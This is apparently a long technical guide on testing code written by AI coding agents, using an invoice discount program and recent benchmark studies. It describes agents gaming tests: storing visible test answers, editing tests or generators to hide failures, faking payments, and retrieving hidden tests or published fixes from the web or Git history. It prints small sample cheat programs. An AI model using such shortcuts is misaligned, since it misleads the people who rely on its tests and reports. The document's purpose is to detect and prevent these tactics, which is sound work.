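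Still, the stronger version produced a bug-finding test for only 87 of the 318 methods on average, up from 45 with the buggy code. One reason is that the description comes from the faulty code. Zhao and colleagues had people read all 318 descriptions that each of two models wrote with the stronger prompt. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions, 15% described the buggy behaviour and 62% the corrected behaviour. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21% and 47%. The rest described neither. Even when Gemini described a method correctly, its tests often missed the bug, finding it in only 80 of 198 such methods.

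The invoice program would probably be among the failures. One of the buggy methods in the study compared two pieces of text and wrongly reported a difference when they were stored in different ways. A model can work out what that method should do from its name, `equals`. But nothing in the name `amount_due`, or in the rest of the code, suggests that a $100 order should be charged full price. A model that reads `total >= 100` will reasonably describe a discount on orders of $100 or more. This technique can recover general programming conventions, but the shop's owner has to supply the discount rule.

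The owner of the invoice program does have a specification, and a model can work from that directly. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tested this on ten real bugs from a Java library for handling text and numbers. They turned each bug's fix into a plain-language requirement, then asked five models to write an oracle from the requirement alone, with no code beyond names and types. The oracles' average agreement with a hand-written reference ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. For four of the five models, the oracles agreed more on average with the reference than with the actual program, so the models were mostly following the requirement. The models did well on a rule about whether one position comes at or before another, which resembles the $100 boundary, and badly on one that required counting digits to choose a number type.

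This is a pilot study of ten bugs, and its requirements probably made the task easier for the models. The researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the fix, so it concentrated on the behaviour that had gone wrong, which an ordinary specification might cover in half a sentence. Hamidi and colleagues got a less encouraging result on deliberately hard faults. They gave models inputs known to trigger the fault and had the models write the expected values from an explicit specification. The corrected tests caught at most about 30% of the faults, up from 1% to 2% with the original expected values. Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still have to check the oracles.

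### A different model, or agreement among many answers

A second model might interpret "over $100" correctly where the first keeps misreading it. But both models may make the same mistake, as many pairs of agents did in a repeat of the missile-launch experiment.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much combining varied programs improves reliability. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so asking the same model to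 approach the task differently is a poor substitute for using a second model. These results are about programs, and applying them to tests assumes that a model misreads a problem in much the same way whether it is writing a program or a test.

Another approach is to generate many programs and tests and see which agree. ConVerTest, which Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, introduce, works without any existing code:

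1. The model writes the skeletons of many tests, with inputs but no expected values.
2. It completes each skeleton several times, and the method keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several candidate programs from the description, questioning and revising each one.
4. The method runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Each group's score is the number of tests it passes times the square root of the number of programs in it. A program from the highest-scoring group becomes the reference, and the method discards every test that it fails.

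The researchers tried this with three models on two sets of Python tasks. Before the last two steps, between 51% and 77% of the tests were valid, meaning they passed on a program known to be correct. Those steps raised the share to between 84% and 91% and kept at least 89% of the valid tests.

The method works when mistakes are scattered, because wrong answers then rarely agree with each other. When programs share a misreading, their wrong answers agree and can outscore the correct ones. Suppose the model writes five invoice programs and ten correct tests, one of which expects a $100 order to cost $100. If four of the programs misread the boundary, they pass nine tests and score 9 × √4 = 18. The one correct program passes all ten and scores 10 × √1 = 10. A misread program therefore becomes the reference, and the method discards the only test that would have exposed the mistake. If only one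 program had misread the boundary, the correct group would have scored 20 against 9, and the method would have kept the test.

How often this happens depends on where the mistakes come from. Taherkhani and colleagues sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. In 28, the model expected behaviour that nobody had asked for, and such inventions may well vary from one attempt to the next. In another 12, the model misread an edge case. A further 12 came from an unclear or incomplete description, a problem that every program and test written from that description may share.

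### Examples and a specification from a person

The owner decided what the discount should be, so the owner can say what a $100 order costs without interpreting a written rule. The owner can give the agent one worked example, that a $100 order costs $100, and the agent can turn it into test code. The program based on the misreading will fail that test.

People are not especially good at thinking of test inputs. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests by a model that was given relevant project material with general-purpose tests that people had already written for the same code. The model's tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing tests detected 17.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who weren't looking for these bugs, but it suggests a division of labour. The agent proposes inputs, including awkward ones such as $99, $100 and $101, and the owner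 fills in the expected values. It is better to leave those values blank than to have the agent suggest them, because a busy person may approve a plausible $80 without working it out.

Filling them in can also reveal a problem with the rule. Under this specification, a $101 order costs $80.80, which is less than a $99 order. An owner who compares those figures might decide that the discount should apply only to the part above $100. Tests derived from the original sentence would not reveal this problem.

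The Thoughtworks developer has been trying a version of this called Approved Scenarios. A small program built for the application shows test scenarios in a readable form, and a person checks each result carefully before freezing it. If the result later changes, a person has to approve it again. The developer calls this a good building block but offers no measurements.

A specification is the strongest option because it covers all cases, not only the ones somebody lists as examples, and any number of people or models can write tests from it. But that extra strength depends on checking the specification, since a person wrote the one for the invoice program and the agent still misread it. The owner, or a model that hasn't seen the code, can look for cases the wording leaves to the reader, and the owner can add the answers: "Orders over $100 get 20% off. An order of exactly $100 pays full price."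 Ron and colleagues cite earlier research that identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as important sources of shared faults. The second sentence in the example removes such an ambiguity for both the code and the tests.

Neither remedy helps if the owner meant "$100 or more" and wrote "over $100" by mistake. Code that correctly followed the written rule would pass good tests and still charge the wrong amount, at least until the owner worked through an example. People can't work through examples for every function. Doing so makes most sense where a wrong answer costs money or is hard to reverse, as when a program charges cards.

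Recording the source beside each expected value, as Mughal and Bilal recommend for oracles in general, helps whoever later sees the test fail judge whether to suspect the code or the test. A comment such as "from the owner's examples" or "copied from current output" takes seconds to write.

### What the agent's own tests are still good for

Tests that an agent writes can help it work even if they are weak evidence that its code is correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed how agents used such tests in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 reported issues from Python projects, and an agent solves an issue if its repair passes the benchmark's own tests.

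In their test files, all five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print statements and five assertions per task, counting only the tasks that it solved and wrote tests for. Printing what `amount_due(100)` returns requires no expected value, so it can't enforce a wrong one. It only shows the agent the 80, and the agent may or may not notice the problem.

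Models that wrote more tests did not tend to solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Other differences between the models could explain this, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions and compared each model with itself. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 issues, the same number as before. It solved 27 issues it had previously failed, but failed 27 it had previously solved. It also produced 20% more output. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it read 49% fewer tokens and solved 304 issues instead of 317. With the same instruction, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 33% fewer tokens and solved 291 issues instead of 300.

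None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tests are worthless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Also, agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests and quick checks of their own. The study does, however, give reason to doubt that a large number of new tests is a sign of good work.

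An agent's tests need the least outside help when they look for crashes. If the total reaches the invoice program as the text "120" instead of a number, Python stops with an error at the comparison, so the problem is clear without consulting the discount rule. An agent can easily try hundreds of odd inputs like this. Two of the TDD solutions in the Thoughtworks trial crashed on malformed input when they should have returned an error message, and their tests had missed it. Some judgement is still necessary, because stopping with an error is sometimes the right response to bad input. These tests also wouldn't find the $80 invoice, because the program produces it without an error.

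## How should behavioural tests be designed so that a shortcut fails them?

The simplest way to test the discount rule is to fix one order and its correct charge in advance. Such tests are quick to write and easy to read, but an agent that can read them can also store their answers. If the owner adds a $150 order to the visible tests, the stored-answer version needs only one more entry to pass again:

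```python
STORED = {50: 50, 120: 96, 150: 120}

def amount_due(total):
    return STORED.get(total, total)
```

The last line looks up the order in the table and charges full price if the order isn't there. The same shortcut works for much larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose C compiler looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs.

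Fixed examples can miss honest mistakes too. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write post-conditions, which are functions that decide whether a program's output is correct for a given input. The researchers' hand-written tests ran every branch of the reference programs, yet 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 functions that passed them turned out to be wrong when the researchers added automatically generated tests. Claude 3.7 is an old model, but its age doesn't explain why the hand-written tests missed these mistakes.

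### Property-based tests

A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a property-based test checks it on many computer-generated inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool for this in the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes the rule and, where necessary, a generator, which is code that produces random inputs of the right kind. The tool tests the rule on 100 inputs by default and prints any input that breaks it.

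Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. With it, the owner of the invoice program could test that nobody pays more than the undiscounted price:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 100_000))          # order totals in cents
def test_never_above_full_price(cents):
    total = cents / 100
    assert 0 <= amount_due(total) <= total
```

This property is true, but it catches none of the four bad versions. The stored-answer and edited-test versions never charge more than full price, the misreading charges too little, and the fake-payment version calculates the price correctly. A program that returns 0 for every order would also pass. The test would catch a program that added 20% instead of subtracting it, but not much else.

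Weak properties are tempting because they are easy to state. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order. A program that loses half the list but sorts the rest passes, and so does one that always returns an empty list. The test also has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

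A stronger property for the invoice program states the exact charge for a range of orders:

```python
@given(st.integers(10_001, 100_000))     # $100.01 to $1,000.00
def test_20_percent_off_over_100(cents):
    total = cents / 100
    assert abs(amount_due(total) - 0.80 * total) < 0.01
```

This test catches the stored-answer and edited-test versions, since both charge full price for almost every order in the range. To pass by storing answers, an agent would need 90,000 entries, which is much more work than computing the percentage. The test misses the fake-payment version because it never makes a payment, and the misreading version because its range starts one cent above the boundary. The one-cent tolerance keeps the test from failing a correct program that rounds to whole cents.

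Before relying on a property, it helps to look for the simplest program that would satisfy it. For the first property above, finding one takes a few seconds. Mutation testing automates a similar check by making small faults in the code and seeing whether the tests fail.

### Generators, shrinking and seeds

A strong property is of little use if the generator rarely produces the inputs that matter. Claessen and Hughes warn that large numbers of trivial tests can give a "false sense of security". To test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, they generated random lists and kept only the sorted ones. Short lists are much more likely to be in order, so 49 of the 100 tests used an empty list and 32 used a list with one element. They fixed this with a generator that produced sorted lists directly.

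The invoice program has the same problem. One generator in the QuickCheck paper draws whole numbers from −20 to 20. If somebody used it for order totals in dollars, no order would qualify for the discount, and the edited-test version would pass a test of the full rule every time.

Random inputs are also a poor way to find a fault that affects a single value. Suppose a test of the full rule draws totals from $0 to $200, with every cent equally likely. Only one of the 20,001 possible totals exposes the misreading. The chance that 100 draws include it is 1 − (20,000/20,001)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. With 10,000 draws, the chance is still only about 39%.

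When a property fails, the first failing input is often needlessly complicated. The edited-test version might first fail on an order of $731.46, which gives no clue to the fault. Shrinking tries simpler inputs and keeps those that still fail. Here it would end at $100.01, showing that the fault begins where the discount should. Andy Gill, a QuickCheck user, added an early form of shrinking, and Hypothesis now does it automatically.

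A random generator produces the same inputs whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the seed never changes, a property-based test becomes a fixed list of examples, and an agent that can run the test could print the inputs and store an answer for each. The run used to judge the finished code should therefore use a new seed and record it, so that somebody can replay a failure. Hypothesis' *Reproducing failures* explains that a replay may still differ if the test depends on something outside it, such as timing.

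With fresh seeds, a test may fail after a change that had nothing to do with the fault, because the new inputs include one that nobody had tried. Running the recorded seed on the previous version of the code, with the same version of the test, usually shows whether the fault is new.

Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and tries them first on the next run. But upgrading Hypothesis or editing the test can invalidate the saved inputs, so Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* recommends adding a line such as `@example(10_000)` to the test for any input that must always be tried. An order that once exposed a fault is a good candidate.

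### Metamorphic relations

The strong property above contains the discount formula, which is easy to calculate. For many programs, nobody has an independent way to calculate the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other instead. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route through a large network. But if every road can be travelled in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so if the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong.

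Chen and colleagues build new tests from ones that have already passed. In one example, a faulty program searches a sorted list but sometimes skips an element. It finds the correct position of 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The new tests search for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, and both expose the fault.

Suppose the invoice program adds up the prices of an order's lines before it applies the discount. The total should not depend on the order of the lines:

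```python
def invoice_total(lines):
    return amount_due(sum(lines))

@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 200)))     # line prices in whole dollars
def test_order_of_lines_does_not_matter(lines):
    assert invoice_total(lines) == invoice_total(sorted(lines))
```

This relation also misses all four bad versions, because each calculates its charge from the sum alone. It would catch a program that starts discounting lines only once the running total has passed $100. With lines of $60 and $70, that program charges $116 in one order and $118 in the other, instead of the correct $104. The test uses whole dollars because computers round decimal fractions, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit, and an exact comparison could then fail a correct program.

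A more useful relation for these cheats is that adding $10 to an order already over $100 raises the charge by $8:

```python
@given(st.integers(101, 1_000))           # order totals in whole dollars
def test_10_dollars_more_costs_8_more(total):
    increase = amount_due(total + 10) - amount_due(total)
    assert abs(increase - 8) < 0.01
```

The stored-answer and edited-test versions fail, since their charges usually rise by $10. The misreading and fake-payment versions pass. So would a program that charged $5 too little on every discounted order, because the error cancels out when the test subtracts one charge from the other.

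A relation can also sound obvious but be false. Under the shop's rule, a $101 order costs less than a $99 order, so a test that adding an item never makes an order cheaper would reject the genuine program. Similarly, when Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck on one of their own programs, it found no errors in the main part of the code but did find errors in the properties they had written for it.

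### Boundary tests

Since random inputs will probably miss an order of exactly $100, somebody should choose it deliberately, along with the nearest possible amounts on either side:

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("total, expected", [
    (99.99, 99.99),
    (100.00, 100.00),
    (100.01, 80.01),
])
def test_discount_boundary(total, expected):
    assert abs(amount_due(total) - expected) < 0.01
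```

The misreading fails on the $100.00 order. The stored-answer and edited-test versions fail on the $100.01 order, where they charge full price. The fake-payment version passes on all three orders. The $99.99 order exposes none of the four versions, but it would catch a program that starts the discount at $99.

These are also fixed examples, so a lookup table with three more entries would pass them. They are most useful alongside generated inputs, preferably where the agent can't read them. As with any fixed example, the expected values should come from the owner or the specification.

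Text also has boundary values, and the empty string is an obvious one. An agent in the study by Naziri and colleagues tested a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB by generating random strings and comparing the results with those of Python's own replacement function. The results differed when the original text was empty. ArangoDB returned no value and a warning instead of the correct result, an empty string. The developers merged a fix the next day.

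### Negative tests

A negative test gives the program something that it should refuse:

```python
@given(st.integers(-100_000, -1))         # negative totals in cents
def test_negative_total_is_rejected(cents):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        amount_due(cents / 100)

def test_declined_card_leaves_invoice_unpaid():
    invoice = process_order(total=120, card=DECLINED_CARD)
    assert invoice.status == "unpaid"
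```

The first test passes only if the program stops with an error for every negative total. The original four-line program fails because it would charge −$50. The one-line specification doesn't cover invalid orders, so the owner has to add a sentence such as "Reject an order with a negative total" and name the error. Otherwise, honest work will fail the test. If the genuine version and the four bad ones all have this check, the test can't distinguish the genuine version from the others.

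The second test catches the version with fake payment, because its mock approves every card. The other three bad versions pass because they handle payment correctly. A program that rejected every order and never marked an invoice paid would pass both tests, so negative tests always need tests of ordinary orders alongside them.

Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, argues that people can't trust a language model wherever it has the option of doing something poorly. Each of these tests removes some of those options and leaves others open. The table assumes that all the versions reject negative totals:

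| Test | Stored answer | Edited test | Fake payment | Misreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge never above full price | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| 20% off every order over $100 | **caught** | **caught** | missed | missed |
| Order of lines doesn't matter | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| $10 more costs $8 more | **caught** | **caught** | missed | missed |
| $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 | **caught** | **caught** | missed | **caught** |
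| Negative total rejected | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Declined card leaves invoice unpaid | missed | missed | **caught** | missed |

The boundary and declined-card tests together catch all four shortcuts. Adding a test that every order over $100 gets 20% off stops an agent from passing with a longer table.

### A compiler that accepted invalid programs

People easily forget negative tests, which check that a program rejects invalid input, because they normally give a program valid input. Claude's C compiler is an example of what can go wrong. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and it must reject programs that break the rules of the language. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler from scratch. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and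 other feedback that guided the agents.

Those tests were extensive and included the GCC torture tests, over 900 C programs that developers use to check compilers such as GCC, the standard open-source one. Carlini reports that Claude's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including this one. It could also compile the Linux kernel and large open-source projects such as the database SQLite.

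Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues then ran the compiler on SpecBench's C tests. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. Of the held-out tests, 88 combined several language features, 150 came from the torture tests, and 61 contained invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The agents had already worked with the torture tests, so those 150 were not truly held out for this compiler. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid combinations correctly, and nearly all of the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates came from the invalid programs. Unlike GCC, it accepted a program that passed three values to a function that takes two, one that declared the same variable twice, and one that stored text in a numeric variable.

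A score of 83.3% means about 50 failures. If the compiler handled 97% of the 238 valid programs correctly, at most about seven of those failures came from valid programs. By this rough estimate, the compiler let through at least 43 of the 61 invalid programs.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this difference a reward hacking gap, but they present no evidence that the agents avoided the error checks on purpose. They attribute the gap to the torture tests, which check only that valid programs produce the correct output. Testing with the Linux kernel, SQLite or many more valid programs could not have exposed the gap, but testing with a few invalid ones would have.

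The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to what they cover. Before writing any tests, it helps to list the kinds of behaviour the specification requires, and afterwards to check that each kind has at least one test. For the invoice program, the list would include orders it should refuse and cards the bank declines. The list can still omit something, but an owner can review ten lines more easily than 900 tests.

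The compiler also made more mistakes on valid programs than its 99% score suggests. Regehr (2026) discusses results in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 random C programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another.

### Agents that write property-based tests

Writing a good property takes thought, and agents can now do much of the work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a piece of Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, and tests them with Hypothesis. It examines each failure, then revises the test if the failure looks like a false alarm or writes a bug report if it doesn't. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports across 100 Python packages, at $5.56 each.

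One useful property was that splitting a dictionary (a set of labelled values) into pieces and rejoining them should restore the original. A function in a package for Amazon's cloud service failed this check because it kept returning the first piece. Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs to the packages' developers, who merged fixes for three.

Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent beyond Python libraries, to ten programs including PostgreSQL, GCC and PyTorch. With Claude Opus 5, it led to 180 bug reports. Developers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet answered the other 68. Other people had also reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, leaving 65 new ones. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or hangs. The rest concerned wrong results, which a search for crashes would have missed.

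How many of the alarms are false depends on how much filtering has taken place:

| Alarms that people judged | Study | Real bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of distinct test failures | Naziri and colleagues | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Random sample of the agent's reports, without the lowest-scoring fifth | Maaz and colleagues | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Reports to which a model gave full marks | Maaz and colleagues | 18 of 21 (86%) |
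| Reports that people had read and reproduced, counting only those with a verdict | Naziri and colleagues | 109 of 112 (97%) |

The rows come from different programs, models and judges, so they don't measure how much each filter contributes. The samples are also small, and the two reviewers in the study by Maaz and colleagues often disagreed before settling on a verdict. Still, a team that lets every failing property block a change should expect many false alarms, at least until somebody reviews the properties.

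Agents also seem to neglect negative tests. Naziri and colleagues estimate that only 6.1% of the agent's tests mainly checked whether a program rejects invalid input. A team that wants such tests should ask for them.

Both studies had agents test established code that other people had written. An agent that tests its own code can put the same misreading into the property:

```python
@given(st.integers(10_000, 100_000))     # should start at 10_001
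def test_20_percent_off_over_100(cents):
    total = cents / 100
    assert abs(amount_due(total) - 0.80 * total) < 0.01
```

The range now includes an order of exactly $100, so the test requires a charge of $80 for it. The genuine program fails as soon as the test draws that order, while the misread program passes no matter how many inputs the test generates.

Agents do write mistaken properties. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, the agent tested that a function for calculating the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The function sometimes returned another day, but its maintainers replied that this was intended, because the date belonged to a different calendar. The maintainers could correct this false alarm. If the agent had also written the function, with the same belief about calendars, the test would have passed and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

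A second model may not help, because it can make the same mistake as the first. One task from Prasetya and colleagues defined a "stutter" as the same letter repeated, but the best answers from Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 both accepted repeated digits too.

The generator needs as much review as the rule, because an agent can make a failing property pass by excluding the input that breaks it. Naziri and colleagues found a case of this in a test of PyTorch. The agent reported the failure, but its final test no longer produced the calls that caused it. In the invoice program, adding `.filter(lambda cents: cents != 10_000)` to the generator would hide the misreading from a correct test of the full rule without changing the assertion.

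## What do held-out tests catch, and how can they be kept hidden?

An agent can store a test's answer, or remove an awkward input from the test's generator, only if it can open the test. The owner of the invoice program can therefore hide some tests from the agent and run them after the agent finishes. The stored-answer version then fails on any held-out order over $100 other than $120. The edited-test version fails too, because the agent can't change an expected value in a file it never receives.

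However, a hidden test still checks only the cases it was written for. If no held-out test uses an order of exactly $100 or a declined card, the misreading and fake-payment versions pass both the visible and the held-out tests.

### How many held-out tests are enough?

Suppose the code gives the right result for a share p of all inputs, and the owner draws m inputs at random for the held-out tests. The chance that the code passes all of them is pᵐ:

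| Share of inputs handled correctly | Chance of passing 10 tests | Chance of passing 30 tests | Tests needed to bring the chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost zero | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 2,995 |

By the same arithmetic, if code passes all m random tests, the owner can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/m of inputs. That limit is roughly 10% after 30 tests and 1% after 300.

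If order totals are picked at random between $0 and $200, the stored-answer version is right about half the time, so five tests will usually expose it. Exposing the misreading would take about 60,000. Drawing totals from the shop's sales records can take far fewer, because customers' totals aren't random. If 2% of real orders come to exactly $100, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including one. The owner can also expose the misreading with a single test by deliberately choosing a $100 order.

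The formula also assumes that each test is drawn independently. Thirty tests that all order one item for less than $50 will catch little more than a single such test would.

### Tests that combine features

The easiest way to get held-out tests is to set aside a random part of the existing tests. This catches code that stores the answers to the visible tests, but the held-out tests miss the same kinds of errors as the visible ones.

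Suppose the shop adds a $10 coupon, and the specification says to subtract it before checking whether the order is over $100. The existing tests check the discount without a coupon and the coupon on small orders. One faulty program applies the discount first and the coupon afterwards. It correctly charges $96 for a $120 order without a coupon and $40 for a $50 order with one. The program passes all the existing tests, no matter how the owner splits them into visible and held-out tests. A new test with a $105 order and a coupon exposes the fault, because the correct charge is $95 and the program charges $74.

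Ten features can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a test suite that checks one feature at a time covers none of these combinations. On EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found that randomly splitting the tests into visible and held-out sets added little.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues built SpecBench, published in May 2026, around combinations. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a specification, starter code and visible tests that exercise one feature at a time. The held-out tests, on average 93 per task compared with 59 visible ones, mostly use several features together. A reference program passes both sets, so every task is possible. The benchmark's measure is

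gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The researchers did about 2,000 runs using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and a third agent with several other models. A search program repeatedly asked each agent for revisions and used the visible score to decide which version to keep or develop.

Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, depending on the search method. Gaps were also larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team can't use length to predict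 the gap on a particular project.

The stored-answer compiler from this benchmark shows how selecting code by its visible test score can favour a cheat. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose the table because it had the higher visible score. A team that always accepts the version that passes the most visible tests would make the same choice.

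Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier study by the same group, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The share of attempts with a better visible score but no real improvement rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

One possible remedy for the faults that hidden combinations expose is to show the agent some combinations as well. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried this while keeping the held-out tests the same, and the results were mixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, which the researchers attribute to conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks it hardly changed. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each accounting for about 9 points, so its 26-point improvement may amount to only about three tests.

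### How much of the gap is cheating?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking. They reason that the held-out tests require only what the specification requires, so a genuine program would pass both sets.

Ordinary faults also produce a gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests, even when the agent hasn't cheated. Suppose a program handles each interaction between features correctly 95% of the time, and a typical held-out test depends on five interactions. The program passes about 77% (0.95⁵) of those tests. If the visible tests involve no interactions and the agent has fixed every visible failure, the gap is 23 percentage points. Larger programs have more interactions, so ordinary faults alone could make the gap grow with program length.

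The researchers read the finished programs and found support for this explanation. The usual fault was that an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts couldn't share information. One SQL database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code didn't recognise columns from a second table. The researchers say this agent was not deliberately cheating. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if limited ability were the main cause.

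Some of the held-out tests go beyond combinations, such as the invalid programs that exposed the weakness in Claude's C compiler. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would lose 20 points on that task.

SpecBench has no comparison with an agent that receives the specification but no visible tests. If that agent's held-out score were just as low, aiming at the visible tests could not have lowered the score. SpecBench also has no comparison with human programmers. The gap between visible and held-out scores is good evidence of how far visible results overstate a program's quality, which an owner needs to know before using it, but it is probably much too high as an estimate of how often agents cheat.

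The gap can also be zero because the code doesn't work at all. Some of the compilers in SpecBench failed both sets of tests equally for this reason. An owner should therefore look at the held-out score as well as the gap.

### Answers in the repository and on the web

Held-out tests lose much of their value if the agent can find the answers. This is a particular risk for benchmarks made from old bugs, because the developers have already published a fix, often with the tests that the benchmark hides.

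Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 study by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, using the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read Claude Opus 4.8's attempts without knowing which had passed, and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts, and in the project's Git history, the record of every saved version, in 9%. One agent found a web page with the hidden tests and the official solution. Another got hold of hidden test files and copied the error message the tests checked for into its code.

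Cursor then reran the benchmark with both routes closed. It replaced the history with a single saved version before the agent started, and blocked the network except for downloads from approved package sites. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The two results for Opus 4.8 measure different things. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, the agent looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the published fix. Because the block also removed documentation and other legitimate uses of the web, some of the 14-point drop may be unrelated to copied fixes.

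Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, isolated the effect of the version history. They kept the internet off and compared scores on the standard SWE-bench Pro files with scores on copies without any later versions. Removing the later versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points. Most of the other models' scores barely changed.

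However, Cursor found a difference of less than one point for Opus 4.6, even with web access also blocked. The instructions may explain this. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls, and an agent that explores more is more likely to find the fix. Jain also notes that the size of the drop depends on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues saw a large effect when they told agents to read a file's history before editing it, which is normal advice on a real project. With that instruction and the original history, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.7% when the later versions were removed.

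The benchmark's builders can easily miss this kind of leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the setup code for one set of tasks removed later history from Python projects but left it in the others. After a full cleanup, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower.

An agent can find the original fix in the repository's history or on the web, so both routes have to be closed. In an example from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent searched the history for the number of a reported issue and found the fix. A developer with the same task would sensibly do this too.

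Blocking particular commands is weaker than removing the Git history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark setup that forbids web retrieval and the commands `git log` and `git show`. If an agent's settings don't allow such a ban, the researchers search the record of its run afterwards and mark successful runs that used either command as failures. But `git diff` and `git blame` can also reveal a fix. The rule would also wrongly fail an agent that looked only at old versions of the code for an honest reason.

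Held-out tests for a private program are less likely to leak through the web, but they can still leak through Git. If the owner of the invoice project committed the tests and later deleted them, they remain in the project's history, and an agent can recover them with one command. The tests should therefore never enter a repository that the agent receives. StrongDM, a security software company, keeps its hidden scenarios outside the code for this reason.

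### Specifications that describe the hidden tests

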